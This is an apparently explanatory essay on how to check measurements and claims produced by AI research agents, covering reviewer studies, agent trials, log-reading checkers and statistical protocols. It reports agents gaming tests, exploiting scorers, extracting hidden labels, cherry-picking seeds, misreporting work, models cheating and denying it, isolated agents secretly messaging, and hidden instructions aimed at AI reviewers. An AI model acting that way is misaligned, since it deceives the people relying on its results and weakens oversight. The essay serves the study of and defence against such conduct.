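The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall fell when papers contained more than one, as careless papers usually do. Even small drops matter because a reader wants all the errors found. If a paper has five errors and a checker finds each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all five 95% of the time. At 80% per error, that falls to about a third of the time.

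The test also counts only errors that fit the codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to keep revising and don't claim is complete. They measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% doesn't show how many false alarms the newer model raises. They also found the checkers' confidence scores too poorly calibrated to show when a person can skip reviewing an alarm.

An AI checker has scanned all 1,000 APE papers. According to *The Economist*, quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), it found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842, in some cases enough to invalidate the main finding. False alarms can't explain most of the 842. Even if the checker caught 99% of the papers with a severe error and wrongly flagged half of the rest, about 700 papers would need to have real severe errors for it to flag 842.

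*The Economist* also had a verification company, Refine, check 100 human papers accepted by the top five economics journals. Refine's AI models, with a human reviewer checking the serious errors, raised 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, and one paper in ten had a grave error. The checkers and the definitions of a serious error differed, and the journals had already selected the human papers, so 84% and 10% are only roughly comparable. The 42 issues per paper better illustrate the problem with precision, because few editors would read that many comments on every accepted paper to find the one in ten with a grave error.

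### Papers with no experiments behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on machine-learning papers that GPT-5 wrote without running any experiments. GPT-5 made up the results and drew figures from them, following one of five strategies or all five together. The strategies included claiming huge gains, comparing the method only with convenient baselines, and adding precise-looking p-values and error bars.

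Jiang and colleagues had three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) score each paper, then averaged the scores. They used 200 real submissions to the ICLR conference to set two pass marks. The stricter mark was meant to accept about the same share of real papers as ICLR does, 32%. A real paper scoring at the looser mark had at least an even chance that human reviewers had accepted it.

Depending on the strategy, the AI reviewers accepted 32.0% to 67.0% of the fake papers at the stricter mark and 49.0% to 82.0% at the looser one. So fake papers did at least as well as real submissions typically do at ICLR. Claiming huge gains worked best. (The abstract in the conference record of Jiang and colleagues gives a maximum of 18%, but the results table in the full text has 82.0%.)

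At least one of the three reviewers raised a concern about integrity in 31% to 52% of the fake papers. Even when o3 raised a concern, it gave the paper a passing score 26% to 52% of the time. Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication as part of the review led them to raise more concerns but also to accept more papers.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the models only whether a paper contained fabricated or unsupported material, using 50 fake papers and 50 real ones. The o3 model flagged 98% of the fake papers and 84% of the real ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 submissions were fake, o3 would flag about 847 papers, including 49 of the fakes. About 6% of the flagged papers would be fake, compared with 5% of all submissions. Some of the real papers may have contained unsupported claims, so some of those flags may have been correct.

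These models are from 2025, and progress on CRED suggests that current ones would do better. But the reviewers saw only the text, a limit that a stronger model can't fully overcome. If an invented table agrees with the invented figures and the gains are believable, the text may contain no evidence of fabrication. The fake papers weren't even tailored to the reviewers, since GPT-5 got no feedback from them and Jiang and colleagues excluded hidden instructions to the reviewer. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that people have since used such instructions in published figures.

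### The trial of 936 studies

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint released by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in November 2026, describes a trial in which the reviewers could also use the code. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit. Most experiments used language models small enough that others could rerun the experiments.

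The agents also kept a claim ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, or about 2,000 per study, to the output files behind them. Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from those files, and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. Negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, whereas Gunsilius and colleagues had asked their agents for a compelling finding. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

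A number can match its output file and still be wrong if the program that wrote the file is wrong. This problem came up in the last week, after one laboratory had founded a journal with agents as editor and referees. The referees read only the text of submissions, and their 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, or under four cents each. When the account ran out of credit and the referees stopped, the editor agent read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each. One program checked its answers by looking them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. The third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

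The editor's warning reached the other agents, and less than two minutes later one of them checked its own submission. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

The journal also tested its text-only referees on 16 flawed drafts and on corrected versions of the same drafts. They caught the flaw in 11 of the 16 flawed drafts (69% recall) but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions (a 63% false-alarm rate), because those versions openly described the limitation. An objection was therefore very weak evidence that the flaw was still there. The editor concluded that referees who see only the text can't distinguish disclosed flaws from concealed ones. Such referees also give agents a reason to leave limitations out of their papers.

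Criticisms from the text-only referees became more useful when a guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Text-only referees can therefore suggest what to test, but an editor who rejected a conclusion over each untested major criticism would have been wrong about half the time, and ignoring the minor ones would have meant missing 24 real problems.

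Running the code helped less with catching errors of interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so the number in such an abstract may be correct even though the conclusion is unfounded. Agents also mistook equipment faults for discoveries. In one case they plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger linking each point on that plot to its output file would not catch this mistake, because the files are genuine.

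Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. According to Maier, two Gemini models made that comparison by reading the text of 202 agent papers and 202 human preprints and rating them. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which followed a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. In a separate check, all 21 configurations of text-only judges failed a basic test with scrambled words, so such ratings are weak evidence of rigour.

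### The argument for reading logs

Code shows what a program would do when run, but not how the agent arrived at it or what else the agent tried. For that, a checker needs the log of the run, which contains the instructions, each action and its result, and the final output with its grade. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a score alone can't support the conclusions people draw from it. For example, an agent that fixes a bug gets the same score whether it understood the bug or copied the solution from a later version of the code.

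Reading logs can also reveal that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline part of τ-Bench, a test in which agents act as customer-service staff. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that the stronger agents failed more often than the weaker ones. Language models then read the logs of the suspicious tasks, and the researchers checked each case by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, for example because the official answer broke the airline's own policy. The 13 agents averaged 20.8% on the original tasks and 40.0% without the faulty ones, using a score that counts a task only if the agent would succeed five times in a row.

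Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmark tasks wouldn't remove the need for logs, because developers can't foresee every shortcut and more capable agents will find more of them. KernelBench supports this, since Zhang and colleagues still found false kernels after adding stricter tests.

One objection to automated checking is that long logs need an AI reader, which can be wrong in the same ways as the agent and so needs checking itself. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model that does the task poorly can still be a competent reader. They recommend comparing the reader's labels with human labels on logs that weren't used to write its instructions. They also suggest deciding by purpose whether to favour recall (missing few cases) or precision (raising few false alarms). If the question is whether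 a coding agent ever deleted a database, the reader should aim to miss nothing, because a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. If the aim is to estimate how a behaviour affects success, missed cases and false alarms both distort the estimate.

Evidence from Luo and colleagues suggests that logs and code help automated checkers catch bad results, but their checker was still wrong about a quarter of the time. It was one 2025 model, which answered a single question about each project. More recent checkers go through the log piece by piece.

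### Checking a run while it happens

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) describe a checker of this newer kind in *RIDAR*. It looks for 14 types of violation, from the first idea to the written paper, including using test data, exploiting a faulty scoring program, making up citations and misreporting the work. One agent, running GLM-5.3, reads the log in segments, notes the task's rules and the results so far, and proposes violations with the lines that support them. A second agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, accepts or rejects each proposal and then searches the log for violations the first missed. The checker uses models from two developers because a model tends to favour its own kind of output.

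To test RIDAR, 17 AI researchers marked the violations in 60 runs averaging about 800 steps. RIDAR's precision was 87.1% and its recall 83.3%. Without the second search, it found only 38.9% of the violations, at a precision of 93.2%, so adding that search more than doubled recall and lowered precision by about six points. Using a cheaper model in the second role lowered recall by 29 points. The researchers may also have missed violations in such long logs, and any of these that RIDAR caught would count as false alarms.

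Siow and colleagues then used RIDAR to check 300 new runs by six combinations of model and agent software. It reported 3,964 violations, about 13 per run, with at least one in 299 of the runs. If its precision was the same as before, about 500 of those reports were wrong. More than half of the reports were of misreported work or inflated claims about a contribution.

However, the researchers had made some violations easy. They told the agents not to use the test files but left them within reach, and they set limits on time and computing but didn't enforce them. In the tasks where agents had to improve a score, 48% of runs exploited the test cases or the scoring program. This is good evidence that an instruction alone doesn't keep agents away from the test data, but it doesn't show what they would do if the harness hid that data.

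RIDAR can also work during a run. The first agent reads the log as it grows, and when it finds a violation, the software sends the working agent a correction. When the working agent tries to finish, the software keeps the session open until the checker has read the rest of the log. Across 60 runs, an average of 9.4 violations remained at the end, 36.8% fewer than the average of 14.9 in earlier runs of the same tasks without intervention.

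Of the 328 violations that disappeared, 198 were misreported work or faulty citations. An agent can often fix these by rewriting the report, which makes the report more honest but doesn't improve a weak experiment. GLM-5.3 both gave the corrections and helped count the violations afterwards. If it misses some kind of fault, that fault would be neither corrected nor counted, so the real improvement may be smaller than 36.8%.

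In eight of the 60 pairs, the run with intervention ended with more violations than the one without. Siow and colleagues examined the 67 violations that remained in those eight runs and found that the live checker had missed 85% of them, some because they were apparent only from the complete log. Agents rarely ignored or rejected a correction that reached them, so detection is the bottleneck, at least for these models.

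### Errors that leave no trace

Some errors would get past a checker that read every line correctly. If a 4% speed-up comes only from a lucky memory layout, the code, the log and the report are all consistent, and rerunning the code on the same machine gives 4% again. A good checker could point out that all the timings came from one setup, but only measuring again on other setups would show whether the gain was real.

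A checker may also miss the same errors as the author. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, only 4% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but the full 20% do when they miss the same ones. About two-thirds of the agents in the 936-study trial ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families overlooked the same things. Using models from several developers should help, but it's unclear how much, because they learn from much of the same text and may share assumptions about what a normal experiment looks like. Torres summarises one team's account of a protein-design contest, in which a separate reviewing agent helped but didn't guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. An author and a checker could both miss an outdated baseline, for example, if their training data ended before the better method appeared.

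Unrecorded runs are even harder to catch. If an agent tries 50 useless variants and keeps only the files from the best one, the folder is consistent, and a claim ledger would link the reported gain to a real run. Only the other 49 runs would reveal the selection effect, and the agent may have overwritten them or launched them from a temporary script that it later deleted. A log written by the agent contains only what the agent chose to include. RIDAR could find so much because it collected the whole sequence of actions, but even that covers only one session, so an agent that started over after a disappointing first attempt would have a clean log for the second.

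## Rules for accepting a number from an agent

Some errors don't show up in a log, so whoever sets up the experiment has to prevent them. Most of the rules for this predate AI agents. Researchers have tested some of these rules on agents' work but have only proposed others.

### Before the run

The engineer first writes down the claim, the metric, the baseline and the number of runs. For the log-reading routine, the claim might be that the new version reads a particular two-gigabyte file at least 1% faster than the current release, with both versions compiled the same way. The metric might be the average time from the start of the program to its last line of output.

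With a written plan, a reader can catch an agent that changes the question after seeing the results, for example by reporting only the file size on which its version wins. Writing the plan takes a few minutes. The evidence for written plans is good but indirect, because the imaginary employment trial compared free choice with a test fixed in advance, not agents with and without a written plan. The contract in *Beyond Execution* is a more detailed version of such a plan.

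The agent must be able to read the plan but not edit it. Otherwise, it can adjust the plan to fit the results, and the file will show no sign of the change.

### How many runs

The number of runs depends on how noisy the timings are and how small a gain matters. An approximate formula is:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of runs per side, so the whole comparison takes 2n runs. The noise, σ, is the standard deviation of the results across runs, and δ is the smallest gain worth detecting, in the same units. The value z₁ sets how rarely a useless change should pass, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. The value z₂ sets how often the test should detect a real gain of size δ, and is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection (80% power).

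The formula comes from the standard error of the difference between two averages, which is σ√(2/n). For a test to detect a gain 80% of the time, the gain has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

With 2% noise, detecting a 1% gain takes about 63 runs per side, and detecting a 5% gain takes 3. But the formula assumes σ is known, and someone with three runs per side has to estimate it from those timings. A t-test accounts for this, and with three runs per side it would detect the 5% gain only about 64% of the time. A fourth run per side raises that above 80%.

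Halving δ quadruples n, so small gains take many more runs to detect. Underestimating the noise also leads to planning too few runs. If σ is really 3%, the 1% gain needs 142 runs per side instead of 63. In machine learning, if scores vary by half a point from seed to seed, showing a half-point gain takes about 16 training runs per side.

*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026), which ranks language models by the speed, memory use and energy consumption of the code they write, gives some realistic noise levels. It timed every solution seven times on a dedicated machine that ran one job at a time. The typical standard deviation was 1.3% on short programming problems and 2.8% on longer programs. By the formula, seven runs per side would detect gains of about 2% on the short problems and 4% on the longer programs. *PerfArena* similarly counts two solutions as tied if their times are within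 1.7% on the short problems or 3.7% on the longer programs. Checking and measuring the solutions to the short problems took 246 hours, about six times as long as generating the code.

The noise is much larger when the claim is about an agent instead of a program. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) built *HPCAgent-Bench*, a benchmark of 722 small programs for agents to speed up, and gave some of the tasks to the same agent 20 times. On a text-matching task, one model's speed-ups ranged from 0.51× to almost 100×, because it chose different algorithms in different sessions. Budanaz and colleagues applied the same formula to the logarithms of the speed-ups. With 40 tasks and one session on each, they could reliably detect the effect of a new tool or prompt only if it made the agent's code at least 1.3 to 2 times faster, depending on the model. A claim that a new prompt improves an agent's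 results by 10% therefore needs far more than one session per task.

### After a search through many variants

These figures assume the agent tried only one new version. If it tried 50, the engineer can either correct for the number of versions tried or run a new test of the best one.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of variants. With 50 variants, each has to pass at 0.1%, which raises z₁ from 1.96 to 3.29 and the number of runs needed to detect a 1% gain from 63 to 137 per side. Timing the baseline and all 50 variants 137 times each takes 6,987 runs, or nearly five days at a minute per run.

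Confirmation takes much less time. The agent times each variant once, picks the fastest, and then runs the winner and the baseline 63 more times each, for a total of 176 runs, or about three hours. The final test needs no correction as long as it uses only the fresh runs, because it tests one variant that the agent chose before those runs began.

Confirming a result with a few extra runs protects against false gains, but it doesn't help an agent find real ones. If each variant is timed once, a variant that is truly 2% faster has about a one in eight chance of coming first. Timing each variant ten times raises that chance to about four in five, but takes 500 runs instead of 50.

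A failed confirmation also counts as an attempt. If an agent submits ten useless winners for confirmation one after another, there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass as faster. The plan should therefore limit the number of confirmations, or the engineer should correct for it.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

An agent can get the score it needs to improve its work without having access to the program that calculates it. A separate service can hold the timer, the scorer and the final test data, receive the agent's code and return a number. This rule prevents many of the shortcuts that spoiled the GPU results, and it has been tested on agents more than most of the others.

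In HPCAgent-Bench, a judge outside the agent's reach generates random inputs from two secret seeds, one for practice scores and one for the final grade. In one test of weaker protections, Budanaz and colleagues used fixed inputs, and one agent's program stored its answer and returned it whenever the same data appeared. The program scored 5309× on the fixed inputs but only 20× on new ones.

Another agent tried to infer the hidden input size from its score by submitting code that slept for a time that depended on that size. This didn't help, because the final grade used different inputs. On a third task, the agents could read the program that generated the practice inputs, which always put the target item in the same part of the list. Twelve of 36 final answers searched that part first and would miss an earlier match. A private generator that added earlier matches revealed this flaw.

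Building such a judge takes work, and hiding too much from the agent worsens its results. In two sets of comparisons, agents without practice scores achieved speed-ups 14% and 19% smaller than agents that had them. Allowing several final submissions instead of one made little difference. It is therefore sensible to give agents unlimited practice scores and one final grade on new inputs.

Hidden tests alone are not enough to justify accepting an agent's number. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 optimisation tasks to seven combinations of model and agent software, and checked the results with hidden correctness tests. Some speed-ups still looked too large, including one of 492.8×. An expert read the agents' code and logs and found that some agents had studied how the benchmark exercised the program and written code to suit it. Cui and colleagues discarded seven such results.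 They re-ran six of these cases under instructions that ruled out the shortcuts, and the new speed-ups were between 1.0× and 13.1×.

Reading code and logs takes an expert's time. An audit that starts from surprising results will also miss wrong results that look believable, such as the 1.741× score of a GPU kernel that computed the wrong function. Cui and colleagues had only one expert and ran each combination once per task, so their remaining figures are also rough.

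A scorer can also be beyond the agent's control and still be inaccurate. Rua and colleagues sent each program five times to the public judge of the website LeetCode. For each program, the longest measured time was typically 26% above the shortest, and in the worst case it was 8.5 times as long, so they built their own timer.

### Treating both sides alike

Each side should start from a clean state, with a new process or container, an empty output folder, and no files from earlier runs. Both sides should then get the same untimed warm-up. This guards against warm state but adds some setup time to each run. The engineer can check whether the warm-up is long enough by lengthening it and seeing whether the result changes. When Rua and colleagues tripled theirs on a sample of problems, the typical running time changed by 0.8%. For C# programs, it fell by 3.1%, so the original warm-up had probably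 been too short for them.

The engineer should use the current version as the baseline and time it again in the same session instead of copying an old figure. This guards against a stale baseline and any change in the machine since the last measurement. Timing the baseline again doubles the number of runs, which the formula already counts.

The harness should also mix runs of the two versions in random order. If a laptop's processor slows down as it heats up, whichever version runs second will look worse. Strict alternation removes most of that bias, but it can coincide with something that happens at regular intervals, such as a background task. Shuffling the 126 runs avoids both problems and takes almost no extra effort. This recommendation comes from general experimental practice, not from tests with agents.

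Varying the setup is the only one of these steps that deals with a lucky memory layout. It needn't increase the number of runs, because the harness can time both versions once in each of 63 setups, with different link orders and environment sizes, instead of 63 times in one setup. If the gain varies between setups, the comparison may need more runs, but users would also experience that variation. Mytkowicz and colleagues showed that varying the setup works for ordinary compiled programs.

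Repeating the measurement on a second machine is a stronger test. Budanaz and colleagues timed agents' answers again on a computer with a different processor and graphics chip. They left out answers written specifically for the first machine, including 29% of those in C. Between 93% and 99% of the rest still gave correct results, depending on the language, and the tasks with the largest speed-ups on one machine tended to have the largest on the other. The size of the speed-ups changed, so a report should name the machines on which its number was measured.

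### A contest that tests its records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. A run counts if the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it was not trained on, is at most 3.28. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) reproduces the rules as of February 2025.

Because the loss varies from run to run, entrants have to submit enough logs to show that their recipe's average loss meets the target, with a p-value below 0.01, so one lucky seed can't set a record. The rules don't require a similar test to show that the new recipe is faster than the old one.

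After record 21, the organisers changed how they timed runs. Until then, the clock had started after ten training steps so that the processors could warm up, which left the model's first ten steps untimed. Under the new rules, the warm-up uses dummy data and the clock covers all the real training. The organisers also banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds per run but needed about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

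They then timed record 21 again, and its time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. This 3.8-second increase was larger than the 3.5 seconds by which record 21 had beaten record 20. Comparing the new time with record 20's old time of 2.992 minutes would have made record 21 look slower. A fair comparison needs both recipes timed under the same rules.

Baselines also become outdated quickly in this contest. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record fell from about three minutes to two minutes and 20 seconds during 2025. The guide to a similar contest, *record submissions*, requires an improvement in loss of at least 0.005 nats. A minimum is useful because, with enough runs, even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant.

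In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code worked for two weeks on a version of the speedrun contest where the aim is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. They used about 14,000 processor-hours on about 10,000 runs. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

This version of the contest also has a statistical test to stop people from winning by picking lucky seeds. But testing each recipe separately doesn't account for a search on this scale. Suppose an agent tests 100 recipes whose true loss is just above the target. At a threshold of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is up to 63%. Running the winner again with new seeds would deal with this, as rerunning does for program timings.

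### After the run

The harness should log every run, including the failures, with the code version, machine, seed, settings and result. This requires little more than disk space and lets readers catch selection effects by counting the attempts.

Prime Intellect describes two mistakes agents made when they kept the records themselves. Claude wrongly reported that Codex had never repeated an experiment with different seeds in one phase of the project, because it looked for file names ending in "_s2" when Codex's ended in "_seed2" or "_seed1234". In another phase, a monitoring agent gave Codex's best result as 3,027 steps and missed a run that had reached 2,949. A log with fixed fields, which the harness fills in automatically, would make both mistakes less likely.

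Complete records are still uncommon. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released random seeds or run records.

Each reported number should also have an entry in a claim ledger. If the entry names the experiment and the metric as well as the value, the ledger catches invented numbers and numbers from the wrong run. The 936-study trial showed that a ledger is workable even at that size.

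Finally, someone other than the agent should re-measure the winner, with new seeds or inputs and preferably on another machine. A separate program can do this if the agent has no access to it. Re-measurement takes more work than following the other rules, which is a reason to save it for results that matter. It exposed most of the false GPU speed-ups and many of the false claims in real repositories, the best record of any of these rules.

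### VeriLoop's seven gates

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, turned several of these rules into software in November 2026. An agent enters each claim in a ledger as "proposed", and the software changes it to "supported" only when it passes seven checks, or gates:

| Gate | What it requires | How the software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | A complete log that nobody has changed | Checks the file's size, end marker and hash (a code computed from its contents) |
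| G2 | At least the planned number of seeds | Reads the number the agent entered |
| G3 | No choices made by looking at test data | Reads a label the agent entered |
| G4 | A result for every planned baseline | Looks for an entry in the ledger |
| G5 | Runs with parts of the method removed, to see whether each part matters | Reads the count the agent entered and looks for a log of these runs |
| G6 | No rewording of the claim after the latest evidence | Compares the order of the ledger entries |
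| G7 | A measure of uncertainty, if the plan has three or more seeds | Searches the logs for ± signs, intervals or p-values |

The speedrun supports the idea behind G5. When the agents removed parts of their best recipe one at a time and retuned some settings, they saved about 20 more steps, because some of the parts had been making the recipe worse.

Several gates rely on the agent's own report without checking it. An agent that chose its method by the test score but entered "validation" would pass G3. G6 can't show that the claim existed before the first run unless someone has saved a copy elsewhere. G7 accepts any interval, even a badly calculated one. A user can also waive a gate by giving a written reason. The gates therefore seem better at catching what an agent forgot than what it misreported.

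Yang and colleagues evaluated VeriLoop on 16 project folders, nine sound and seven flawed, but they removed the ledgers first, so they did not test the gates directly. The results apply to the other parts of the system: a search for each reported decimal in the logs, a scan of the code for suspicious patterns such as hard-coded results, and an AI auditor that reads the files.

The two automatic parts flagged five of the seven flawed folders and two of the nine sound ones. They flagged one of the five for an unrelated reason. In one of the sound folders, the report said a score was "1.4598 percentage points below" another, and the software couldn't match this with −1.4598 in the log. Codex, as the auditor, correctly classified all 16 folders as flawed or sound in each of three attempts.

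This result is promising, but the test was very small. Finding all seven flaws is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 65%. Yang and colleagues had planted five of the seven flaws, and they could see these folders when they completed the automatic rules. They also changed one folder's label from flawed to sound after an internal review. Under the original label, Codex would have missed one of eight flaws.

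In a later test on 18 new reports, VeriLoop's automatic parts wrongly flagged only two of 289 decimals. But none of the reports had the faults that the tasks were designed to provoke, so the share of new errors VeriLoop would find is unknown.

### Faithful records of bad experiments

A ledger can accurately record an experiment that makes no sense. One of VeriLoop's flawed folders had a script that added up the errors in one part of the data and divided by the size of the whole dataset, so every error rate it produced was wrong. The automatic checks found nothing because the script ran successfully and the report matched the log. Claude Sonnet, as the auditor, missed the fault in all six attempts.

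More record-keeping would not have helped there. Someone has to read the code or test the harness on a case with a known answer. Two such tests are easy. The engineer can time a program against an identical copy of itself, which should show no difference, then add a delay that makes one copy 5% slower and check whether the harness reports 5%. These tests reveal a broken timer or a bias towards one side, but not an unrealistic workload or a badly tuned baseline. To catch those, someone who knows the subject has to read the plan, preferably before the run, when it is easier to change.

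The ledger is still useful when the design is bad. A reviewer can use it to trace a strange number to the script that produced it and, after finding the fault, to identify the other numbers from that script.

### Rough numbers and numbers to rely on

Applying every rule to every number would make exploration very slow. With 2% noise, 176 runs are enough to screen 50 ideas and confirm one of them, or to test a single idea properly with 50 runs left over. Early in a project, screening many ideas first is usually the better use of compute.

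HPCAgent-Bench already uses two standards. In its experiments, the practice score was the fastest of five runs on one input. That is good enough for deciding what to edit next, but it would be a poor basis for a published claim. The final grade used four inputs with five runs each, compared medians, and counted a difference only if it passed a statistical test.

A number can be rough if the agent uses it only to choose its next step. It needs the full protocol once other people will act on it, for example by merging the code, publishing the result or using it as a baseline. A report that an idea doesn't work also needs the full protocol, because a variant that looked 2% slower in one noisy run may be faster.

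A rough number could end up in the final report. The harness could prevent this by marking every exploratory result and keeping marked results out of the tables, though this proposal is untested. From the start, the agent should have no access to the scorer and the harness should log every run, because nobody can add these two rules later.

| Rule | While exploring | Before others rely on the number |
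|---|---|---|
| Plan | A sentence about the goal | Claim, metric, baseline and number of runs, saved where the agent can't edit them |
| Runs | One or a few per variant | The number from the formula, all of them fresh |
| Scorer | Out of the agent's reach | Out of the agent's reach, with new inputs or test data |
| Baseline | A recent timing | The current version, equally well tuned and timed in the same session in random order |
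| Setup | One machine | Several memory layouts, and a second machine if possible |
| Records | Every run | Every run, with each reported number tied to a file |
| Re-measurement | None | By someone other than the agent |

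## What safety research needs from an agent's measurements

AI safety researchers depend heavily on three kinds of measurement: a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, such as the share of hacking exercises it completes; the rate of some bad behaviour, such as lying or cheating, over many runs; and the effect of a training method meant to improve a model's behaviour. Agents can measure all three, and the usual pitfalls apply, but here the direction of the error matters a great deal.

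### When a low score is the welcome one

In a dangerous-capability test, a low score is reassuring, and many ordinary faults lower the score. Readers suspect the opposite error, a number that is too high, when they hear that a program runs ten times faster. Suppose a model can complete 40% of a set of hacking exercises, but half of its runs stop early because the test machine runs out of memory. If the harness records those runs as failures, the score is 20% and the model looks safer than it is. A team that hopes to release the model has less reason to look for a fault at 20% than at 80%.

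A weak attempt, like a broken harness, can make a model look less capable than it is. A tester who allows one try, a short time limit and no tools may measure much less than a determined user could get from the model. Agents seem prone to this mistake. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they tried ideas on tiny datasets and presented the failures as findings. An agent that did the same in a safety test would report that a model can't do something dangerous after only a weak attempt to make it do so.

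Running a known solution through the harness, as Agarwal and colleagues did with a hand-written kernel, can expose a broken harness. It won't reveal a weak attempt, because the known solution doesn't depend on the model's skill.

Cheating inflates a model's capability score. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. An inflated score makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is usually the safer mistake. But counting a run with cheating as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the exercise honestly.

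Errors in the other two kinds of number are likely to make a model look safer than it is. A checker that misses half of a model's lies halves the measured rate of lying. AISI calls its own cheating rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by building shortcuts into its tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes them, but it can't measure cheating by other means. When researchers use a noisy score to pick the best of many training methods, the selection also makes the resulting model look better behaved than it is.

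### No failures in 100 runs

The most serious behaviours may also be rare, so a test can easily miss them. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model completes 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs. A model that misbehaves 2% of the time would still have a 13% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, a model that does a million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

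These limits assume that the checker notices every failure. If it notices 80% of them, the limits rise to about 3.7% and 0.12%.

They also assume that the runs are independent, but runs that share a prompt or a harness are not fully independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 prompts with 100 runs each. If a given prompt either always triggers the behaviour or never does, the test amounts to only 30 observations, and up to 9.5% of similar prompts could trigger the behaviour. Most real tests probably fall between this case and full independence. A shared harness can distort the result even more. If a bug disables the tool that the model would have misused, every run will show no misuse, whatever the true rate.

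Runs can also influence each other, as when the agents in Vaid's experiments copied their teammates' cheats. A setup meant to isolate agents may not prevent this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cyber test had been exchanging messages.

### Agents on a supervision problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open problem in safety research. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this with two models. A small, weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a larger one learns from those labels. The aim is to train the larger model to perform much better than the small one.

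The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and a method brings the student to 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

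Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total. They shared their findings and code, and recovered 0.97 of the gap for about $18,000. One of their methods, which recovered 0.75, kept only the half of the training data where the teacher's labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the examples.

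The result shows that agents can make fast, cheap progress on this kind of problem. It's weaker evidence that they are better researchers than people, because the two human researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents also did much better when people helped with strategy by giving each one a different starting direction. Without that help, they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

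### Four ways to raise the score

Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels away from the agents and scored their predictions on a separate server, much as the rules for accepting an agent's number recommend. The agents still found ways around it:

- They extracted labels from the server. An agent submitted its predictions twice, changing only one answer, and the higher score revealed which answer was right. It did this for the five questions it was least sure about.
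- They picked lucky seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.
- They found patterns in the data. In a second task, which was to judge answers to maths problems, the most common answer was often correct.
- They ran the code. In a third task, which was to judge whether programs were correct, the agents wrote tests and executed the programs.

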